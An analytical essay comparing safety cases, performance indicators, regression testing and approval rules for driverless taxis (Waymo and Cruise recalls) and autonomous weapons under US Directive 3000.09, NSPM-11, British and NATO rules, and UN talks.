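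No federal law in the United States requires a safety case. The proposed SELF DRIVE Act would make manufacturers develop one and make it available to regulators (Sidley, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). A House subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026 (The Lobby News, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, 2026). In June, Holland & Knight (2026) reported that it was still unclear whether the full committee would agree on wider legislation for driverless vehicles. By then, a different committee had approved a framework for driverless lorries by 62 votes to 2. California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed in 2025 that companies submit a safety case with their permit applications.

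According to Smart Cities Dive, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, objected that the draft federal bill did not require companies to submit their safety cases routinely. In testimony to Congress, Brooks (2026) added that companies could start commercial service without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities". The objection is strong, given what happened when nobody properly checked the Nimrod's safety case.

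### Warning signs that a claim is false

A safety case includes predictions about how the taxis will behave in service. UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators to check these predictions. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is probably wrong, even if the taxis have not hurt anyone.

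Deaths are too rare to serve as a warning. A fleet that drives five million miles a week and stays within a limit of one death per 100 million miles would have at most one death every 20 weeks on average. A claim about a more common failure can be checked much sooner. Suppose the fleet encounters pedestrians 100,000 times a week, and the detector may lose a pedestrian for half a second in one encounter out of 10,000. The company should then expect no more than ten such losses a week. If it sets an alarm for 18 or more losses in a week, a detector exactly at the limit would trigger a false alarm in about 1.4 per cent of weeks. If the true rate rose to twice the limit, the alarm would have a 70 per cent chance of going off in the first week.

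Nobody labels the images from a driverless taxi in service, so the company has to find missed detections afterwards. If the detector first reports a pedestrian on an open street at 15 metres, software can trace that person back through the recording to find when the detector should have reported them. This does not work for pedestrians the detector never reports, so the company also needs another check, such as having people label a random sample of recordings.

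The company should decide in advance what it will do after a breach, for example reduce speeds or withdraw from certain streets. Otherwise, managers who already believe in the system may explain the breach away.

### A school-bus fault that arrived with an update

Retraining changes the weights, so the 30,000 clean encounters in the small case are now evidence about a network the taxis no longer run. An update to one component can also undermine evidence about another component.

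American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. Waymo's software had features to keep its taxis from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. These features had caused no known problems at school buses until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' behavior. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software then sometimes classified a taxi that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the taxi drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

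Bloomfield and Rushby call this kind of event a system failure, in which components that each meet their requirements interact in a way nobody anticipated. Anyone reviewing the features for giving way would have found them unchanged.

On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known event in which one of its cars passed a stopped school bus. Engineers investigated an increase in these events in October, and the company decided on 30 October to release a fix. By 17 November, the fix had reached all 3,067 affected cars, and the fault had led to 12 citations but no collisions. An indicator for passing stopped school buses therefore seems to have worked, although the whole fleet wasn't fixed until eight weeks after the first known event.

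Later reports cast doubt on the claim that the fix had worked. Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars because most of the recorded violations had happened after the fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That suggests improvement, but a taxi gets a citation only if somebody sees or records the violation.

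### Freezing, retesting and releasing in stages

The simplest way to preserve the evidence is to freeze the model. The old test results still describe the detector on the road, but the developer cannot correct its known weaknesses. The safety case can also become false without any change to the weights, for example when a new type of electric scooter becomes popular. Chance and colleagues argue that systems whose functions evolve need assurance that continues during operation.

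Regression testing compares the new version with the old one on the same test data. Suppose the old detector missed 100 of 100,000 pedestrians and the new one misses 80. The total has improved, but the new detector may have corrected 70 of the old misses and introduced 50 others. If most of the new misses are people in wheelchairs, the company can no longer rely on its earlier evidence for that group. It should examine every new miss and check the results for each group against the safety case.

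A regression test covers only situations that somebody thought to include, and developers who use the same test set for every release gradually fit the model to it. Recordings are also less useful for testing the planner, because if the new version brakes earlier than the old one, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened. The developer then needs a simulator.

In 2020 Bev Littlewood, Kizito Salako, Lorenzo Strigini and Xingyu Zhao showed that applying an old version's record to a new one can be too optimistic, even when the new version really is better. Assessors are tempted to do this on the grounds that the new version is at least as good. Suppose an assessor thinks the old detector is equally likely to have a failure rate of one in 100 encounters or one in 10,000. If the assessor applies those odds to the new detector and then observes 300 encounters without a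 failure, the expected failure rate is about one in 1,700. But if retraining had improved the worse of the two possible rates from ten failures in 1,000 encounters to three, the expected rate after the same test should be about one in 1,050. A detector that fails three times in 1,000 encounters is much more likely to get through 300 without a failure than one that fails ten times, so the test does less to rule it out.

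A staged release puts the new version into a few cars first. If a new fault appears once every 100,000 miles, 20 cars that each drive 200 miles a day have a 24 per cent chance of encountering it in a week. They would need 75 days to have a 95 per cent chance. A fleet of 3,000 cars would cover the same distance in half a day, but all 3,000 would have the fault. A staged release is therefore good at catching common faults before they spread but poor at catching rare ones.

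These methods work best together. Regression tests can catch the obvious failures, a small first stage can expose common new ones, and the company can use the indicators to watch for the rest as the release expands. It also needs to keep the previous version ready to reinstall.

### What a case might have caught at Cruise

In October 2023, a Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it moved to pull over. The engineering firm Exponent, in an investigation that Cruise's lawyers commissioned, found that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact.

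A safety case for such a taxi needs a claim that pulling over after a crash is safer than staying put. A reviewer would only have needed to ask what the taxi does when somebody is underneath it, which can happen in many kinds of crash, not just when another car throws a pedestrian under the wheels. The question is easier to ask in hindsight, but the situation was foreseeable.

Counting similar crashes would have given no useful warning, because Cruise estimated that such a collision might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles, and its fleet had driven only about five million miles without a driver. An indicator on a lesser claim was more likely to give warning. Cruise could have measured how often its software misjudged where something had struck the car, including in minor bumps, and set a threshold for that rate.

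The crash also showed that a regulator relying on safety cases needs its own access to the recordings, because no argument structure can stop a company from withholding evidence. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because, according to the state, the company had not initially shown officials the part of the video in which the taxi moved again. In 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report in the federal investigation.

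### Waymo's freeway suspension

Waymo's recalls in 2026 involved driving decisions as well as detection. In April an empty taxi on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo responded the same day by excluding times and places where faster roads were at high risk of flooding. A safety case that covered only the detector's accuracy would have missed this failure, because the detector worked. Narrowing the operating conditions was a sensible interim remedy because it limited the safety claim until the company had evidence for a broader one.

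The freeway failures were harder to fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the events up to June, and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) covers the autumn incidents.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In Phoenix, taxis pass ramp-closure signs and enter roadworks six times; Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes |
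| 18 May | In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven taxis drive between cones into lanes with active construction; Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software, and freeway rides begin to resume on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents involve closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more incidents follow |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
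| 19 November | Waymo files a recall for closed freeway lanes, without a final remedy |

Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in other states. The November recall covers all 4,488 of its driverless cars. A second recall, filed the same day, concerned intersections where police direct traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished that fix on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

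Waymo noticed the spring failures quickly and restricted its cars within days, but its evidence that each fix had worked was weak. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo calls the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That is hard to accept after 24 incidents in seven months and two rounds of fixes. The seven incidents on 18 May may have had a common cause, so there may have been fewer than 24 independent failures, but a shared fault still endangers the people working in the closed lane.

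None of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, and Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The overall safety claim may therefore be true even though the claim about roadworks is false. California was still right to act on the roadworks claim, because a car that enters a closed lane at speed could kill several workers, and an average crash rate over city streets is weak evidence about that risk.

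Before it reopens the freeways to Waymo's cars, California wants proof that they can "reliably" detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to Potter. Testing that requires choosing a maximum error rate. If the limit were one wrong entry per 1,000 closures, Waymo would need about 3,000 different closures without a wrong entry to show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars meet it. Its freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel could supply some of these closures, provided that the company counts each intervention by a specialist as a failure. Repeated passes through the same roadworks should count as one closure.

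### Weapons without public recalls

American law makes Waymo report crashes and safety defects, so outsiders can check whether its fixes worked. Armies have only partial substitutes for such reporting on their weapons. They can suspend defective ammunition by lot number, as the US Navy does with notices that reclassify or withdraw particular lots. For a loitering munition, the version of its recogniser could serve as the lot number, and one confirmed wrong strike could suspend every munition with the same weights until investigators had found the cause. This could take far more weapons out of use than withdrawing a batch of shells, because an army's entire stock may run the same version. An army might refuse to suspend them in the middle of a battle, so it should decide beforehand which older version or narrower target list to fall back on.

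The American directive on autonomous weapons already requires regression tests after software changes to check that critical safety features have not got worse. For a learned recogniser, these tests should include civilian vehicles as well as targets, because a new version that still recognises rocket launchers may have started to mistake grain lorries for them.

Much less information is public about weapons than about driverless taxis. The Pentagon has had to report to Congress each year on civilian deaths in its operations, but the reports do not list errors by software version. Armies have a legitimate reason for secrecy, since an enemy could exploit a published weakness, for example by painting a roof to fool the system. That justifies keeping the details from the public, but not from reviewers with security clearance who work outside the weapon's programme.

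An army can still use safety performance indicators, such as how often operators reject a proposed target, how often two detection channels disagree and how often the munition's last images show the wrong object. Suppose the safety case includes the claim that at most 1 per cent of strikes hit the wrong target. If that were true, six wrong targets among 200 strikes with known results would occur less than 2 per cent of the time, so the army should stop and investigate.

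The strikes with known results may not be typical. Images are more likely to get through from open country than from a town where the enemy is jamming the radio link, and towns have more civilians. If the army knows the results of only a third of its strikes, a low error rate among those is weak evidence about the rest. It therefore also needs a threshold for the share of strikes whose results it cannot establish.

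## Who approves an autonomous weapon, and on what evidence

The ministry that wants a loitering munition also judges the evidence that it is fit for use, without an outside regulator. In the United States, the Department of Defense does this under Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Few governments have published a procedure as detailed. The 2012 edition required a review but didn't explain how to get one, the defence analyst Paul Scharre told Breaking Defense. The 2023 edition added the steps.

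### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It leaves out mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, unarmed drones and cyber weapons. Every weapon it covers must be tested, but only some need approval from the Pentagon's most senior officials, depending on how the armed forces intend to use them.

| Intended use | Senior approval |
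|---|---|
| Attacks only targets that an operator has selected | Not needed |
| Defends bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attack, under an operator's supervision, and engages objects only | Not needed |
| Defends deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, under supervision, and engages objects only | Not needed |
| Uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects | Not needed |
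| Any other autonomous use, including a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes | Needed before development and again before fielding |

A munition sent to attack any tank of a given model belongs in the last row. If an operator selects each tank, the munition is exempt, even though the operator may rely on the same recogniser. Commanders may not switch an exempt weapon to autonomous use without approval. This rule matters because, as Just Security notes, some weapons could already work without an operator, and only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous.

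The exemption for defensive systems relies heavily on the supervisor. It would cover a system like the Patriot, whose operators failed to stop it from shooting down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Exempt systems must still meet the directive's rules on testing and operator displays, but the senior officials do not have to verify that they do.

Some cases are hard to classify. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts had found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for them one by one, it is unclear whether the operator has still selected the targets. This hunt also requires different evidence, because telling tanks from other vehicles parked under the trees is harder than following a formation in the open, and the army may have tested only the easier task.

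### What the officials verify

Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group that includes lawyers and testers advises them.

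| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows "appropriate levels" of it | Demonstrations show that displays, training and doctrine allow it |
| Time and area | The weapon will finish within the limits its commander intended, or else stop or ask | No separate item |
| People and objects that are not targets | The design and planned use account for the risks to them | No separate item |
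| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and somebody monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist to establish reliability under realistic conditions | Tests have assessed reliability and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

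Officials must explicitly consider the risk to bystanders only in the earlier review, when they have a design and few test results. Before fielding, they must verify that the testing was in keeping with the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, which partly addresses that risk. It would be better to consider the risk explicitly again at that stage, because a design that looked careful may have produced a recogniser that mistakes grain lorries for launchers.

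The Pentagon's independent test office approves test plans for the largest programmes and any others under its oversight, and it evaluates whether the tests were rigorous enough. But its head, the director of operational test and evaluation, signs neither approval, and the directive gives the office no veto over fielding.

### "Sufficient confidence" without a number

The directive requires realistic tests to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected, and it requires developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels". It does not define either phrase numerically.

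Suppose one programme launches its munition 30 times on a varied range and another launches a similar munition 299 times, both without an unintended engagement. At 95 per cent confidence, the upper limit on the rate of unintended engagements per launch is about 10 per cent for the first programme and 1 per cent for the second. Both programmes could call their testing realistic and rigorous, and the same three officials could approve both.

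The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". If the Pentagon has set such a threshold for a target recogniser, it has not published it. The same official oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for all the non-AI parts of a weapon, and works with the Pentagon's chief AI officer on testable requirements for the Pentagon's ethical principles. Neither task covers the recogniser's error rate. Tests must show that the AI is robust "according to design requirements", so whoever writes the requirements for that weapon decides what error rate is acceptable.

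A single numerical limit in the directive would not suit every weapon. A gun that defends a ship from missiles in mid-ocean should not have to meet the same limit as a munition that searches a valley full of farms. But each weapon should have its own numerical limit before anyone approves it.

### Retrained models and urgent waivers

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Enemy countermeasures belong on this list. When Russian crews began welding sheds over their tanks, for example, a system approved to recognise uncovered tanks would arguably have needed approval again.

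It is less clear whether a retrained network counts as a substantially different algorithm. Requiring a new review after each retraining would mean three senior Pentagon officials had to meet every few weeks, but without any new reviews, their approval would soon apply to a network no longer in use. The directive leaves room for a compromise in which the officials approve a set of limits and a test, and an independent tester checks each new version against them.

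The directive also requires testers to confirm that engineers can correct a dangerous mistake by rapidly reprogramming the weapon on new data. But each correction makes some of the old test results obsolete.

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews at the request of any of the four officials who take part in them. The waiver covers the approvals and the items the officials must verify. Separate sections still require testing and a legal review, but the waiver removes the step where a senior official looks at the results and can refuse approval.

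### The revision due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. According to CSIS, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. No revised text appears to have been made public by early December, so the 2023 edition is still the latest one available to the public. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports milestones from a Pentagon timetable dated 30 November, and a new edition is not among them.

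The memorandum gives little detail on what the update should change. The new text must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's policies, which include both removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and "rigorous" testing. A week later, Senator Gallego of Arizona wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what would offset the risks if the revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced human judgement (Gallego, 2026). According to his office, he also asked whether the Pentagon had assessed attempts by adversaries to deliberately cause incidents with autonomous weapons so that allies would withdraw the use of their bases and airspace. Such an attack is realistic because it needs only one convincing mistaken strike.

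### Assurance in NSPM-11

AI systems adopted for national security must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines each term:

- *Reliability* is performing as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- *Robustness* is keeping up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions.
- *Steerability* is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives.
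- *Controllability* is the ability to monitor a system and correct it.

The definition of robustness is demanding because it requires the system to perform acceptably beyond its stated operating conditions, whereas most assurance for learned models states those conditions and tests within them. A munition could most plausibly meet this requirement by holding fire when it detects unfamiliar surroundings. The definition of reliability is close to the usual one, but no recogniser can operate "without failure", and the memorandum gives no permitted failure rate.

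The memorandum gave intelligence and defence officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. It also calls for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. These two measures could do more for assurance than the definitions, because a common method would make the difference between the 30-launch and 299-launch programmes visible.

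The most contested term concerns suppliers. The government must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can prevent the use of a system that forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* interprets this to mean that a company could not withdraw a deployed model even if it had safety concerns about its use.

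There are good engineering reasons to stop a supplier from updating or disabling a weapon remotely. Remote updates could replace a tested network with an untested one, and an enemy could take control of a remote off switch. But the supplier may be the first to learn of a dangerous fault, perhaps because another customer's copy failed. Waymo could take its taxis off freeways within days of noticing a problem, whereas a munition's supplier would have to persuade the government to act. The government therefore needs an official with the authority to suspend a model version, and it needs to require suppliers to report faults at once.

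According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Hegseth ordered a new policy on 9 January 2026 requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against it. The government argues that elected leaders and commanders, not companies, should decide how to fight. That is a strong argument about authority, but it does not establish that a model is fit for a particular use, because a use can be lawful even if nobody has tested the model for it.

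### Speed as the priority

The US military's AI strategy of January 2026 was mainly about speed. It called for an "AI first" force on a wartime footing, according to *Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The strategy set new timelines and required metrics for how new AI affects the mission. It also redefined part of Responsible AI, the Pentagon's programme for safe and trustworthy systems, to favour models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

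Orders on defence against drones go further in changing the incentives of the people who approve weapons. In a memo dated 28 September, Hegseth told them to treat delay as an operational risk and called for a single process to cut software approvals for systems that testers have already validated from months to days or weeks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Under a corrected version dated 5 November, officials are to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

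Recording the effects of delay is a good idea because they would otherwise go unnoticed. Under the memo, the drone task force also keeps hazard assessments for units to share, which should spare them from repeating each other's work. The risk is that officials create a record when they refuse a request but may not when they approve a weapon on weak evidence. A fair log would include both kinds of decision, along with the error rate the official accepted for each approval.

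### What the auditors found

Delays in weapons programmes often show up during testing. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) attributes them to optimistic assumptions made at the start of a programme, which the weapon later fails to meet in tests. If this explanation is right, cutting tests would hide many of the problems without making the weapons ready sooner.

GAO found that the Pentagon's testing policies fell short of four practices it associates with leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated short cycles, using detailed digital models of the product, and collecting users' views throughout. The gaps were largest in the two acquisition routes that account for most of the spending. Across 79 major programmes, the expected time to deliver a first capability averaged about 12 years, up from 10 years in 2019. GAO made 13 recommendations, of which the Pentagon accepted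 seven, partly accepted five and rejected one.

These practices would suit a learned recogniser, because a tester who joins at the start can insist that the data include ambulances and buses, rather than only reporting at the end that the recogniser mistakes them for targets.

The independent test office has shrunk. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to drop any functions the law does not require and to cut its civilian staff, and he limited the office to 46 people, about half its previous number. In November 2025 he ordered less oversight of testing. GAO had finished its draft by then and did not assess that change. Testing learned models adds to the office's work, though a smaller office may still be able to do what is essential. In its 2023 plan, the office said it needed updated guidance for testing systems with AI.

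The team responsible for Responsible AI is smaller still. By February 2026 it had filled three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI that month, and those GAO examined included automatic target recognition. A council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog summary of the audit. During that time, officials from four parts of the Pentagon had problems that they said the council could have helped with. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and deal with the staff shortage.

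This office's vacancies suggest that the Pentagon lacks people to turn phrases like "robust AI" into requirements a tester could apply. They do not show that anyone has fielded an untested munition, because the office writes guidance and tools and does not test each weapon.

Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual US defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The provision would settle who is responsible for a strike without giving that person the recogniser's error rate.

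### Britain and NATO

Britain's rules are in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, from November 2024. It applies to AI throughout the Ministry of Defence, not only in weapons. Each major part of the ministry appoints a senior officer for responsible AI, and project teams assess ethical risks and must justify their choice of data, model and tests over the system's whole life. The publication has no equivalent of the American list of weapons that three named officials must approve.

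The main practical difference is that British defence standards already require a safety case for military equipment, whereas American officials verify a list of statements. A list is quicker to check, but it makes a weak link between the evidence and the conclusion easier to miss. The British method works only if people apply it well, as the Nimrod showed. Neither the British publication nor the American directive sets an error rate for a recogniser.

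NATO does not approve its members' weapons. In 2021 it adopted six principles for military AI, including reliability, and it later set up a review board to turn them into practical tools. Its revised strategy of July 2024 called for a shared network for testing and evaluating AI across the alliance. Common tests would be valuable even if members did not agree on common limits. If German and American recognition systems both had to classify the same 10,000 civilian vehicles, each army would know how often the other's system misclassified them.

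### What lawyers need from engineers

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Many states that have joined are not known to carry out regular reviews.

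A weapon is unlawful in itself if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective. A lawyer needs little data to decide whether a rifle can be directed this way, but for an autonomous munition the answer depends on how often the recogniser picks the wrong object, and in what surroundings. Without those figures, a legal reviewer can assess only the manufacturer's description of the weapon.

Courts have used accuracy figures before, with mixed results. In 2007 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Milan Martić over rocket attacks on Zagreb. The judges found that the unguided rockets, fired from about 50 kilometres away at the limit of their range, could not hit specific targets in the city. In a later case about Croatian shelling, the trial judges treated shells that landed more than 200 metres from any military target as evidence of an unlawful attack. The appeal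 judges rejected the 200-metre rule in 2012 because the trial judges had not explained where it came from.

The permitted error rate of an autonomous weapon needs a derivation. If an army derives the rate from a search area, a mix of vehicles and an expected military gain, lawyers can examine its reasoning. A round number with no derivation would be as open to challenge as the 200 metres. Even a well-derived rate would not make every attack lawful, because a commander must still weigh the expected civilian harm of each attack against its military advantage.

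### Reliability and predictability at the United Nations

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under a treaty on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus. The treaty's expert group was due to report to its review conference in November 2026. The UN's *New Agenda for Peace* had set 2026 as the target for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons. In July, Just Security judged that the talks had made modest progress but had not reached their core goals, partly because governments disagree about definitions.

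Reliability and predictability come up repeatedly in these talks. A weapon is reliable if it rarely fails, and predictable if its user can foresee what it will do in a given place. A weapon can have one property without the other. An anti-personnel mine is very predictable, since it explodes under whoever steps on it. A recogniser that misidentifies one vehicle in 10,000 is reliable by most standards, but if nobody can say which vehicles it gets wrong, a commander cannot keep it away from them.

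Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and situations of use. Austria, Mexico and many other countries support a binding treaty along similar lines.

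In 2023 the United States, Britain, Japan and several allies proposed draft articles that were based on existing law and relied on national measures such as testing, training and legal review. Russia has argued that existing law is enough. In 2022 China proposed banning only "unacceptable" weapons, which it defined by a combination of extreme features, including that nobody can stop them once they start and that they learn by themselves beyond human expectations. Few planned weapons would meet that description. In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 156 to 5 to press for completing an agreed text, and the United States and Russia voted against.

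The drafts discussed in Geneva include testing and limits on targets, time and area, but no permitted error rate. An error rate would be hard to negotiate and harder to verify, because governments would have to show each other their test data. They could more realistically agree on limits on time and area, which can be stated in hours and kilometres without revealing how a weapon recognises targets.

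### The cost of waiting and the cost of not knowing

People who want faster approval point to the war in Ukraine, where both sides change their drones and countermeasures within weeks. A year-long review would approve a weapon for conditions that no longer exist. They also argue that soldiers die while waiting for better weapons, and that a country fails to protect its people if it loses a war because its enemy moved faster. NSPM-11 adds that competitors are deploying autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight.

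Those who want more evidence reply that untested weapons also lose wars. The US Navy entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, which it had hardly ever tested with a live warhead because the torpedoes were expensive. The Mark 14 ran about ten feet too deep and its exploders often failed, so submarine crews risked their lives for shots that could not sink a ship. The navy did not correct all the faults until late 1943. Faults in a target recogniser can also kill friendly troops and civilians.

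A rough calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a new munition would save ten soldiers' lives a month and proper tests would take two months. If the army tests first, 20 soldiers will die whom the munition would have saved. Suppose also that there is a one-in-five chance that the recogniser has a hidden fault, which the tests would reveal. The fault would send 1 per cent of strikes to the wrong target, and each wrong strike would kill three people.

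If the army would launch 10,000 munitions before anyone noticed the fault, the fault would kill 300 people. The chance of the fault is one in five, so the expected toll is 60 deaths, three times as many as waiting would cause. If the army would launch only 500, the expected toll is 3 deaths, and waiting would cause far more deaths than it prevents. The expected deaths from the fault and from waiting are equal at about 3,300 launches.

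The figures are invented, and counting every death equally is a choice, since soldiers have accepted risks that a family in a van has not. But the calculation explains why both sides can point to convincing cases. An army can justify less testing for a few hundred munitions in an emergency than for a weapon meant for mass use. The Pentagon is planning for mass use. Vincent reports that its new Autonomous Warfare Command, due to reach initial capability by October 2027, is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". The number of launches before discovery also depends on whether the army can find out what its munitions hit.

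The case for speed is therefore strongest for a small, closely watched first release in a sparsely populated area, with testing under way at the same time. It is a weak case for cutting the test office, because that would slow the gathering of evidence and the rest of the program. If GAO is right that unrealistic plans cause most delay, an army could save more time by involving testers from the start than by cutting them out later.

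The table compares the evidence required for a driverless taxi and for an autonomous weapon. The weapon column describes American rules unless it names another country.

| Evidence or power | Driverless taxi | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A public authority separate from the company | Officials of the ministry that will use it |
| Limit on harm | An indicative one death in 10 million hours in the EU; a "careful and competent" driver in Britain; no federal figure in the United States | "Acceptable levels" of unintended engagement, with no published figure |
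| Safety case | Part of the UN regulation adopted in June 2026; no federal requirement in the United States | Required in Britain; American officials verify a list of items |
| Stated conditions of use | Streets, weather, light and speed | Time, area, targets and expected countermeasures |
| Evidence from real use | Millions of miles, mostly with known outcomes | Few combat launches, often with unknown outcomes |
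| Resistance to attack | A certified security management system where UN rules apply | Tests against adversaries who adapt, and protection against tampering |
| Legal review of the design | Approval under vehicle rules | Review under the law of war before fielding |
| After an update | Monitoring in service, and a recall if a safety defect appears | Regression tests, and new senior approval if the change is substantial |
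| Reports of failures | Crash reports and public recall notices | Internal monitoring, with little made public |
| Who can stop it | The company or the regulator | The commander or the ministry; under NSPM-11, not the supplier alone |
| Exceptions | Exemptions from particular vehicle rules | Waiver of senior review in urgent military need |
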